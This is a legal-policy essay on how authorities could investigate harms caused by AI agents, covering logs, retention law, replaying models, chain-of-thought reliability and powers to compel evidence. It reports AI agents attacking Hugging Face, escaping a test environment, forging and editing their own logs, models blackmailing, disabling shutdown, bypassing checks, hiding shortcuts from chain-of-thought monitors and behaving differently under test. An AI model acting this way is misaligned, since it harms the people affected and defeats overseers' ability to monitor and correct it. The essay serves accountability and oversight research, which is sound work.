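From these results the researchers estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. Both estimates are reasonable, but a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. With one untraced message in 100, the upper limit on the share from missing agents is about 4.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With seven missing actions, the upper limit on the share of missing activity is nearly 13 per cent.

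The test had already proved useful on the earlier set of about 285 transcripts. The researchers' sample included 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three to the set. With so small a sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI searched again and traced six of the 15, which left open whether the set held most of the activity or only a minority. It then sampled about 300 messages clearly concerned with the attack and traced 25 per cent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, OpenAI put the true figure at roughly 30 per cent. Without the test, the researchers might have based their account of the attack on less than a third of the evidence.

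A good result still has limits. The sample came from the board, so it could not include messages deleted from the board or sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package service, but the researchers did not check that figure carefully. AI agents also did the tracing, and a mistaken match would make the set look more complete than it was. Finally, a test on one collection cannot show that another exists, such as the batch of transcripts that Anthropic's first scan missed.

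### Missing times and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and assumed a steady pace in between.

To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the check is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches with few of them. This precision was enough for a history of an attack that lasted about three days, but it might not be enough in a fatal case that depended on whether an alert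 reached a nurse before or after an agent changed a dose.

Neither a hash nor a custody record would have exposed the false entries that agents put into about 7 per cent of the transcripts. To find such entries, investigators should compare the logs with a second record that the agent could not reach, such as network logs or the records of whatever organisation was at the other end. Some agents also edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the researchers read, because a separate mechanism had recorded those. A company that wants its logs to count as evidence should therefore write them to a system outside the agent's control.

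### Privacy and deletion

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their crimes. If companies kept every conversation for years in case investigators needed it, they would expose millions of people to leaks and prying by officials for the sake of a few cases. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased.

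After an incident, the conflict is manageable because the right to erasure has exceptions, including for data needed for a legal claim, and a freeze limited to the relevant accounts affects few other people. It is harder to decide what companies must keep before anyone knows of an incident. The European Court of Human Rights has not decided whether states must make AI companies keep logs. A family could rely on *K.U. v. Finland*, in which the Court found Finland at fault because its law had made an effective investigation impossible. A government could answer that Finland's problem was access to data that the provider might still have held, and that forcing companies to store everyone's conversations is a much greater intrusion.

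Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies would store complete logs for a short initial period and extend it if an investigation became necessary. They would keep logs for longer where an agent could do more damage, for instance when it helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. This would work well for an agent that crashes a hospital network, because people notice at once. But the logs would often be gone by the time a family unlocks a dead relative's phone four months later.

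One partial solution is to set retention periods according to how much each type of record reveals about people. Model versions, system instructions and change histories usually contain little personal data, so companies could keep them for years with little risk to privacy. Conversations need shorter limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved customers contracts under which the developer stores nothing. These contracts call for particular care because there may be no transcript unless the deployer keeps its own logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict eligibility rules for them.

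### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act expressly requires logs to be kept, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing or emergency triage. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that these systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which reproduces the Act's text, providers (the Act's term for developers) must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26(6).

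None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date for systems that the Act lists as high-risk by their use is 2 December 2027. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission must write the log duty for machinery into the separate EU machinery regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change.

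Even once the duties apply, they will leave large gaps. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because a vulnerable person confides in it, so the Act might not require anyone to keep logs of the months of conversation before a user's suicide. Where logs are required, they must record "events", which need not mean a full transcript or a chain of thought. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* lists testing and development before a system reaches the market among the Act's exclusions. Even if the log duties had been in force, they therefore probably would not have covered OpenAI's test of its agents.

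In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it if it doesn't. But this duty starts too late to preserve a conversation that the company deleted on schedule before it heard of the death.

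## What access to the model itself can show

Logs and transcripts record only what a model did on one occasion. To find out how likely it was to do the same thing again, or which part of its instructions caused it, investigators have to run the model or examine how its developer made it.

The European Court of Human Rights treats the failure to follow an obvious line of inquiry as decisive against an investigation. In *Ramsahai*, which concerned a police shooting in Amsterdam, the Court criticised, among other things, the failure to stage a reconstruction and to examine the officers' weapons and ammunition. Rerunning a model is similar to staging a reconstruction, and testing it is similar to examining a weapon. Whether such a test is an obvious step depends on what is in dispute. If a transcript shows that a doctor overrode a correct warning, the police may have little need to study the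 model. If a developer says the fatal answer was a freak event, the police can hardly assess that claim without running the model. The Court also considers the practical realities of investigations, so it would be unlikely to require an experiment that would cost millions and resolve little of the dispute.

### The public product and the exact version

The easiest test is to type the victim's questions into the public product. Anyone can do this without the company's permission, and it may reveal a danger that still threatens other users. But the company may have replaced the model or added a filter since the incident, and the deployer's instructions may have changed, so a safe answer today is weak evidence that the victim received a safe one.

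Asking a model why it did something cannot replace testing it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked directly, so a model's denial proves little. An admission may be more useful. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after training had made them so, and that their ratings changed again after further training reversed the damage, but a general self-rating does not explain a particular event.

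Access to the exact version involved in the incident removes doubt about whether later updates changed the model's behaviour. Investigators can then test that version across many similar situations, which takes some computing and staff time. The UK government's AI Security Institute has already had this kind of access. Its paper *Investigating models for misalignment* covers tests of two Claude models and a pre-release snapshot of a third. Such tests can establish a general tendency, but may miss behaviour that depends on the unusual circumstances of one incident.

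If the developer updated the model shortly before the incident, investigators should ask for the versions from before and after. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, has a method for comparing them. As the model writes each word, the method calculates how the update changed the probabilities of the possible next words and exaggerates that change. Behaviour that normally occurs once in a million runs can then appear within far fewer runs. Without the method, investigators would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of seeing it in 200 runs. They can use the method to find behaviour that the update made more likely, but not to measure how often the real model would have produced it.

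### Replaying the incident

Chatbots and agents usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. In a replay, investigators run the same version of the model many times with the original instructions, conversation and tools, and count how often the harmful behaviour recurs.

To reproduce an agent's behaviour, investigators need at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files it was working with, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating the causes of models' behaviour. Live websites and other outside services are harder to reproduce. The essay suggests using a language model to imitate their replies, but every imitation departs from the original events.

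When the incident involves a long conversation with a chatbot, investigators can give the model the recorded conversation up to the fatal exchange and see how it continues. They cannot replay the conversation from the beginning, because the victim's later messages responded to the particular answers he had received.

Suppose they do this 200 times and the model gives the harmful answer six times, a rate of 3 per cent. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of replays and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

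(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

These figures give a range of (0.0396 ± 0.0255) ÷ 1.0192, or about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. If the model had given no harmful answers in 200 replays, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (three divided by the number of replays, as in the test for missing records).

Rates this low matter when many people use a product. If 10,000 users a month reached a similar point in a conversation, a rate of 3 per cent would mean about 300 harmful answers a month. The interval corresponds to a range of 140 to 640. Even after 200 replays with no harmful answers, the company could not rule out 150 a month.

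The figure is also relevant to foreseeability. At a rate of 3 per cent, a company that tested the same situation 100 times before release would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. At the bottom of the interval, the chance would still be about 75 per cent. The developer could hardly call the behaviour undiscoverable unless no reasonable tester would have thought of the situation. But the calculation shows only what the company could have found out. Only test records and staff messages can establish what it actually knew, which may determine whether a criminal investigation is needed.

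A replay rate is weaker evidence of cause. Six harmful answers confirm that the model can produce such an answer under these conditions, which makes a forged transcript or a hardware fault a less likely explanation. They do not show which condition was responsible, or that the victim would have lived if the answer had been different. A low rate does not excuse anyone either, because an unlikely answer can still cause a death.

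Replays can mislead if the model responds to signs that it is in a test. The essay cites research in which Gemini models recognised that a test was checking for a particular kind of misconduct and then chose that misconduct. Other models may behave better when they detect a test, so a replay could make a model's conduct in the incident look either worse or better than it was.

A replay can also be dangerous. Investigators who rerun an agent that attacked a hospital have to give it imitation targets and no route to a real network. The agent could still escape, as OpenAI's agents did from an environment the company had considered isolated.

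### Changing one factor at a time

Investigators can look for a cause by changing one thing and repeating the replays. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method. In one case, they asked why Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code. The function `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

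An investigation of this kind took 5 to 15 experiments and cost $1 to $2. Ag runs cost far more because they are longer. Karvonen and colleagues quote a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus. At that price, 200 replays of three million output tokens each would cost $15,000, which is still modest for an inquiry into a death.

In the example of the fatal conversation, investigators might suspect the deployer's instruction to the chatbot to keep users talking. They could remove it and run another 200 replays. Suppose none produced the harmful answer. If the instruction made no difference, the chance that all six harmful answers would come from the replays with the instruction is only about 1.5 per cent. Investigators who try many changes will sometimes get such a result by luck, so they should confirm it with fresh replays.

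This kind of experiment can help divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. Karvonen and colleagues examined why a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and traced the behaviour to a system instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". The warning-shot essay describes research in which removing an instruction to consider what a situation meant for the model's goals cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86 to 18 per cent of runs. A developer could cite such a result to blame whoever wrote the instruction. The deployer could reply that a safe model would not blackmail someone because of one ordinary-looking sentence. Both may be right, because the harm may have required both the sentence and the model's sensitivity to it.

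Experiments can also at least partly distinguish a deliberate violation from a mistake. The essay describes ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, but stopped doing so once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

In another case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to make a small change to some software, but a check blocked the change because the software already contained many errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the check. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which supported the explanation that it was avoiding work. When the researchers let it choose how widely a reviewer would look, it did not try to hide what it had done, though they acknowledged that this test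 might have confused it.

Nobody can prosecute a model, but it still matters whether the model misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them, because that affects whether the behaviour will recur and what would prevent it. Clearer instructions may correct a misunderstanding, but they may do nothing to stop a model that knowingly ignores them.

### How far to trust the chain of thought

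Investigators will usually get their first ideas about a cause from the chain of thought. Users often see only a summary of it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can leave out hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Investigators therefore need the raw text. They also have to ask how training might have affected it.

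A model can stop mentioning a behaviour while doing more of it, as happened in a training run at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The affected run was small and not part of any released model, so the figures do not transfer directly to a commercial product.

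Other developers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some of the company's training rewards were based partly on the chain of thought. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it. It also noted that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three Claude models to grading in 8 per cent of training episodes.

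Even ordinary training settings can lead a model to write text that misrepresents what it is doing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a common penalty that keeps it close to its earlier version. The model learned to cheat while writing as if it were solving the problem. An investigator who relied on that text could mistake the cheating for an honest attempt.

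Investigators may have less written reasoning to read from the newest models. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without any written reasoning, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). Google described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though still legible. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders details of a model's architecture as well as its reasoning, so that they can check whether the model does much of its thinking outside the written text. An investigator would need the same details to know how much that text could have left out.

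Some evidence also supports relying on the chain of thought. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) studied eleven models and found that their written reasoning remained informative when hiding something would have required reasoning that the model had to write out. OpenAI found that models were generally poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and got worse at it the longer they thought. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control, so an investigator should check how much control the particular model has.

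A model's written reasoning seems to be least reliable when nothing in the prompt openly pushes the model towards an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examines this situation. In a hiring or triage system, for example, a bias could affect the result without ever appearing in the reasoning.

Investigators should therefore give more weight to what the chain of thought contains than to what it omits. If an agent wrote that an action was forbidden and then took it, that is substantial evidence that it was not simply confused about the rule, although it may have treated the situation as a game. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of innocence, especially where training may have discouraged incriminating words. In either case, investigators can use replays to test the explanation that the text suggests.

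### Weights and activations

Current methods usually cannot show why a model gave a particular answer, even with access to the internal computation that produced it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate activations into words or recognisable concepts. They gave an AI analyst a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools made the analyst's predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The result held for two studied models and for AI analysts from three developers.

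The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had actually altered the behaviour. All three tools had worked better in earlier studies on models with implanted secrets. They may therefore help an investigator look for a hidden objective that someone trained into a model, but be much less useful for explaining an ordinary failure.

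Researchers can also alter activations and see whether the output changes, which Karvonen and colleagues did not allow their analyst to do. Li and colleagues tried this on a model that was looking for security flaws in code. When they suppressed an internal pattern linked to identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11 cases. The difference suggests that the pattern contributed to the verdict, but this is far from a full explanation. In a separate experiment on misleading hints, they tried seven kinds of internal analysis and could not isolate a compact mechanism, though they noted that this did not prove there was none.

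For now, a court should not accept an expert's reading of a model's activations as proof of why the model acted, unless experiments on the model's behaviour support it. An expert report could use the format Li and colleagues propose for research claims, which labels each step in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed.

The case law does not support treating analysis of a model's internals as an obvious line of inquiry in every death. Omitting it would be harder to justify where investigators had real grounds to suspect sabotage or a hidden objective. The analysis requires rare specialists and direct access to the model's weights. If the weights leaked, anyone with enough computing power could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

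### Training data and reward records

Replays can show that a model responds badly to a certain instruction, but not how it came to do so. For that, investigators need the training data, the rules for rewarding answers and the versions the developer saved during training. Ezell and colleagues point out that people giving feedback may reward agreeable answers over correct ones, which can teach a model to flatter. In a suicide case, such records could show whether the developer had rewarded the model for agreeing with users in distress.

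Saved versions of a model help to show at which stage of training a behaviour appeared. Goodfire studied a harmful behaviour that the open model OLMo 2 developed while being trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its researchers ranked the pairs by their likely contribution to the behaviour. They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and repeated that stage of training. They compared the retrained models' harmful answers to test whether the suspect data had contributed.

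If someone may have tampered with a model through additional training, investigators can directly compare the versions from before and after. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), researchers gave an AI auditor both versions and the additional training data, and asked it to judge whether the training was malicious.

Retraining the largest commercial models from scratch would be far too expensive for most inquiries. Investigators could repeat a late stage of training or use a smaller model, but neither would prove that a particular training example caused a particular death. The training records may also contain personal data and some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

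The records may matter more for proving what the developer knew than for technical analysis. If the developer found the behaviour in its own tests and released the model anyway, a prosecutor can prove that it knew of the danger without explaining how the behaviour arose.

### What each kind of incident needs

No court has set out what access a state must obtain after a death involving AI. The following would be reasonable starting points, by analogy with the cases on reconstructions and weapons.

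| Incident | Access to the model | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Police shoot a man after a false face match | The exact version with the original image, database and match threshold | Whether officers or their superiors could have expected the error |
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Replay of the sensor recordings, with changes to lighting and speed; past test results | What the software failed to detect, and whether the company knew |
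| A user kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot | Replay from the recorded conversation, with and without suspect instructions; reward and test records | Whether the answers were typical, and what the developer and deployer each contributed |
| Triage software sends a dying patient home | Replay with the patient's data, changing one detail at a time | Which information led to the decision, and whether other patients are at risk |
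| Criminals direct an agent to attack a hospital | Usually logs and transcripts; the exact version if the safeguards are in dispute | Who gave the orders, and how they got past the safeguards |
| An agent attacks a hospital without instructions to do so | Sealed replay with controlled changes; training records; perhaps model internals | Whether the attack was foreseeable and could happen again |

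Investigators can begin with the tests that need fewer resources and seek more access if the cause remains in doubt. The company should preserve its training records from the start, because investigators may not know for months whether they will need them.

### Withdrawn and deleted models

Companies often replace their models, and may withdraw one after an incident because it is dangerous. OpenAI withdrew the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so METR's researchers could not test it, but a company can reactivate an encrypted model. The European Court of Human Rights has held that an effective investigation may sometimes require exhuming a body despite the family's opposition. By analogy, a developer's reluctance to reactivate a model should not by itself rule out a supervised test that could resolve an important dispute.

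Deletion of the model version is more serious, but it does not necessarily prevent an adequate inquiry. The company may still have that version's conversations with other users. If 5,000 of them involved a similar request, investigators can count the harmful answers without replaying anything. They can also test the versions immediately before and after the deleted one. Both kinds of evidence can show that a risk existed, but they are weaker evidence of how the deleted version would have responded in one particular conversation.

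The duty to investigate is one of means, so a state would probably not breach it merely because a company deleted a model before anyone could have known of the death. Its position would be worse if the police knew which model was involved and let the company delete it. A family might also argue, as with missing logs, that the state should have had a law requiring companies to keep the evidence, but that argument has not succeeded for model weights.

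Keeping the weights is less of a burden than keeping everyone's conversations. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The weights usually reveal much less about individual users than their chats do, although models can memorise some of their training data. A developer would also need to keep the software, settings and filters that ran with the model, since the weights alone may not reproduce the product. A sensible new rule would require developers to keep a secure copy of each version for several years after its last use, and longer once an investigation begins. The EU's log duties would not require this, because they concern records of events.

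### Supervised access and security

Companies have good reasons to resist handing over copies of their models. Every copy is another target for thieves, and a police forensic laboratory may be much less secure than a leading AI company. Davies and Bearman note that rivals could use raw chains of thought to train their own models, and that chains of thought sometimes contain dangerous information.

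Investigators can run most of the useful tests on the company's computers, without taking away a copy of the model. They can replay an incident there, and specialists can study the model's activations. The security case for working on the premises is therefore strong, provided the investigators choose the experiments, keep the complete results and can check which version of the model is running. The company's engineers may operate the equipment, but they should not decide which replays count or see the investigators' questions early enough to prepare for them.

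Wijk and colleagues had only the access that OpenAI chose to give them. An official investigation would need the legal power to compel more access, even when the developer invokes trade secrets. Davies and Bearman suggest placing evaluators inside the companies or setting up an independent verification organisation. Either could give investigators people who already know how to run the models, though those people might become less independent over time.

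A separate copy in a secure government facility would be justified in fewer cases, such as when investigators suspect the company has altered the model or when its staff are under criminal investigation. Otherwise, hashes of the weights filed with a court, as with the logs, would be enough to reveal any later change.

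## Powers to compel evidence and the limits of secrecy

An AI company can refuse to provide any of the records and tests described so far unless someone has the legal power to compel it. In *Paul and Audrey Edwards v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights considered an inquiry that lacked this power. Prison staff in Chelmsford had put Christopher Edwards, a mentally ill man, in the same cell as a violent prisoner, who killed him. Three public bodies set up an inquiry, which took evidence for months and published a long and critical report. But two prison officers, one of whom had walked past the cell shortly before the death, declined to attend, and the inquiry could not compel them. The Court found a violation, partly because the lack of this power had made the inquiry less able to establish the facts and partly because the inquiry had sat in private.

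The 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's agents had the same weakness, because the researchers could not compel evidence. After a death, a state that relied only on such an inquiry would probably fail the test of adequacy. Investigators who see only what a company offers cannot know whether it has withheld evidence, although their lack of powers may do no harm if everyone cooperates.

When investigators compel evidence, employees tend to say less because they need lawyers. Investigators can reduce this problem by asking first and using their powers only when someone refuses.

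### What investigators must be able to order

No treaty lists the necessary powers. *Edwards* directly supports the power to compel witnesses, and the Minnesota Protocol adds the power to compel the production of evidence. The other powers follow by analogy from the duty to take reasonable steps to secure the evidence.

| Power | Use after an AI incident | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | Stop scheduled deletion while the parties argue about access | The EU's AI Office, for the products it supervises; courts |
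| Subpoena or production order | Obtain logs, weights, test results and staff messages | The European Commission; US state attorneys general, Congress and grand juries |
| Entry and search | Find evidence that the company has not mentioned | The AI Office, within the EU; police with a warrant |
| Interview under oath | Learn what staff knew and why they acted | Congress, grand juries and many state attorneys general |
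| Order to run tests | Replay the incident on the exact version | The European Commission, through model evaluations |
| Penalties for refusal or false statements | Make the other powers work | All of these bodies, though some must first go to court |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires developers to write and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale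 harm from the most capable models). The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

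Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's access may include the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is responding. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal which tests the Commission ran. This would allow most of the replays and experiments an investigator might want, and far more than OpenAI allowed the outside researchers.

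In July 2026 the EU added stronger powers over AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. The amended text on EUR-Lex allows the AI Office to enter business premises in the EU, copy data, ask staff for explanations and order a company to retain documents. If a company refuses an inspection, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers mainly cover products whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

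National authorities supervise most other systems. *Article 74*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets them see the documentation and the training and test data of high-risk systems. They can see source code only if other checks have proved insufficient and they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but those requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest, so these access rights have little practical effect yet. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, *Article 75* lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

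The Act is a poor substitute for a police investigation because its powers exist to check compliance and assess systemic risks, not to explain a particular death. The AI Office may use the information it collects under the July amendments only for the purposes of the Act, so prosecutors could not count on receiving it.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has a stronger argument that the Act covers GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because it is a public product.

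The Commission has begun to use its powers. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that in early December the EU was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

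The Commission can also use other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after sexual images manipulated with the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Staffing may limit what it can do. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, 34 of whom worked on regulation and compliance.

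### American officials, Congress and the courts

State attorneys general in the United States can demand documents, and in many states sworn testimony, before they sue anyone. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of them subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including minors, health data, user engagement and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users), according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. Such records could be directly relevant to an investigation of a user's suicide. Other subpoenas followed the Hugging Face attack. But attorneys general often use these powers to enforce consumer protection law, and they may settle a case without publishing a full account of what happened.

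Congressional committees can subpoena documents and sworn testimony. Refusing to comply or lying to a committee can be a crime. The inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, which an inquiry into AI safety easily would. However, the majority party usually decides whom to subpoena, so a bereaved family cannot rely on Congress to investigate.

Criminal investigators have the most intrusive powers. American prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that examines suspected crimes, to obtain documents and sworn testimony. They can also ask a judge for a search warrant. In February 2026 Paris prosecutors searched X's French offices in a criminal investigation that had come to include sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Authorities need grounds to suspect a crime before using such powers, and they may lack those grounds when a model has done something nobody intended.

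Civil courts can also order disclosure. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give newspapers and other copyright claimants 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A family could use the same procedure, but only after bringing a claim.

### Trade secrets

A company generally cannot refuse an official order to hand over evidence merely because it contains trade secrets, though it can ask the authority to restrict who sees them. Developers have good reason to ask, because a leak cannot be undone and a few pages about training methods could save a rival years of work.

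The EU's procedure for fining model developers includes a useful way to share confidential evidence. A developer facing a fine may need to see another company's confidential documents to defend itself. The Commission can show the unredacted documents to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not reveal the contents even to their client. It can also require them to read the documents on its premises. An authority investigating a death could offer similar terms to experts working for the victim's family. The Act does not provide for this, but if the authority did so, it could no longer use secrecy to justify excluding the family entirely.

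### Legal privilege

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' conversations with company lawyers during an internal investigation. Companies that want to obey the law need frank advice, and employees may hide mistakes from a lawyer who could be forced to repeat what they say.

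The Supreme Court also held that attorney-client privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. An engineer could therefore decline to reveal what she told OpenAI's lawyers about the June alert, but not what she saw on her screen. Investigators can still obtain logs that a company has copied to its lawyers.

Reports by outside consultants are harder to classify. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to disclose a security firm's report on a data breach. The firm had written it for the bank's lawyers, but the court found the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. OpenAI's lawyers hired CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face attack, so a dispute over disclosing its findings could depend on whether OpenAI would have commissioned similar work anyway. European rules differ from American ones. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice refused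 to extend privilege in competition investigations to communications with a company's in-house lawyers.

When a company claims privilege, a judge or an independent lawyer can read the disputed documents privately and release any that are not privileged. Meanwhile, investigators can interview the company's employees directly.

### Self-incrimination

Government inspectors compelled Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors later read his answers to a jury. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that this made his trial unfair, because prosecutors must prove their case without evidence obtained by coercing the accused. The rule also protects innocent people, who may say damaging things under pressure.

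But the Court excluded from the privilege against self-incrimination material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant or blood samples. Logs, weights and old test results probably fall into this category. Running the model in a replay is more like analysing a blood sample than extracting a confession, because the model already exists, although a company could argue that the replay creates new evidence against it. American companies have even less protection, because the Fifth Amendment privilege does not cover corporations.

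An inquiry can compel an employee to answer and bar prosecutors from using the answers against that person. This helps establish the cause of an incident, but it can damage a later prosecution. Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, this kind of immunity in 1987. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors should therefore secure their own evidence before anyone grants immunity.

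### Users' privacy

A company can properly object if the police demand every conversation on its servers. Many users have told a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and have done nothing to warrant investigation. But in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), which concerned a sexual advertisement posted in a boy's name, the European Court of Human Rights held that users' confidentiality must sometimes yield to the prevention of crime and the protection of other people's rights.

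Investigators can usually begin with the accounts of the victim and any suspects. If they need to know how often a model gave similar answers to other people, the company can search its records under their supervision and remove names before anyone reads the results. The New York order shows that a court can require this on a large scale. Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user described her employer and illness, so investigators should also limit who can read the records and delete their copies when the case ends.

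### National security

In 1948 an American military aircraft crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and three of the dead were civilians. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the government's refusal without reading the report. Decades later a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures but not the secret equipment.

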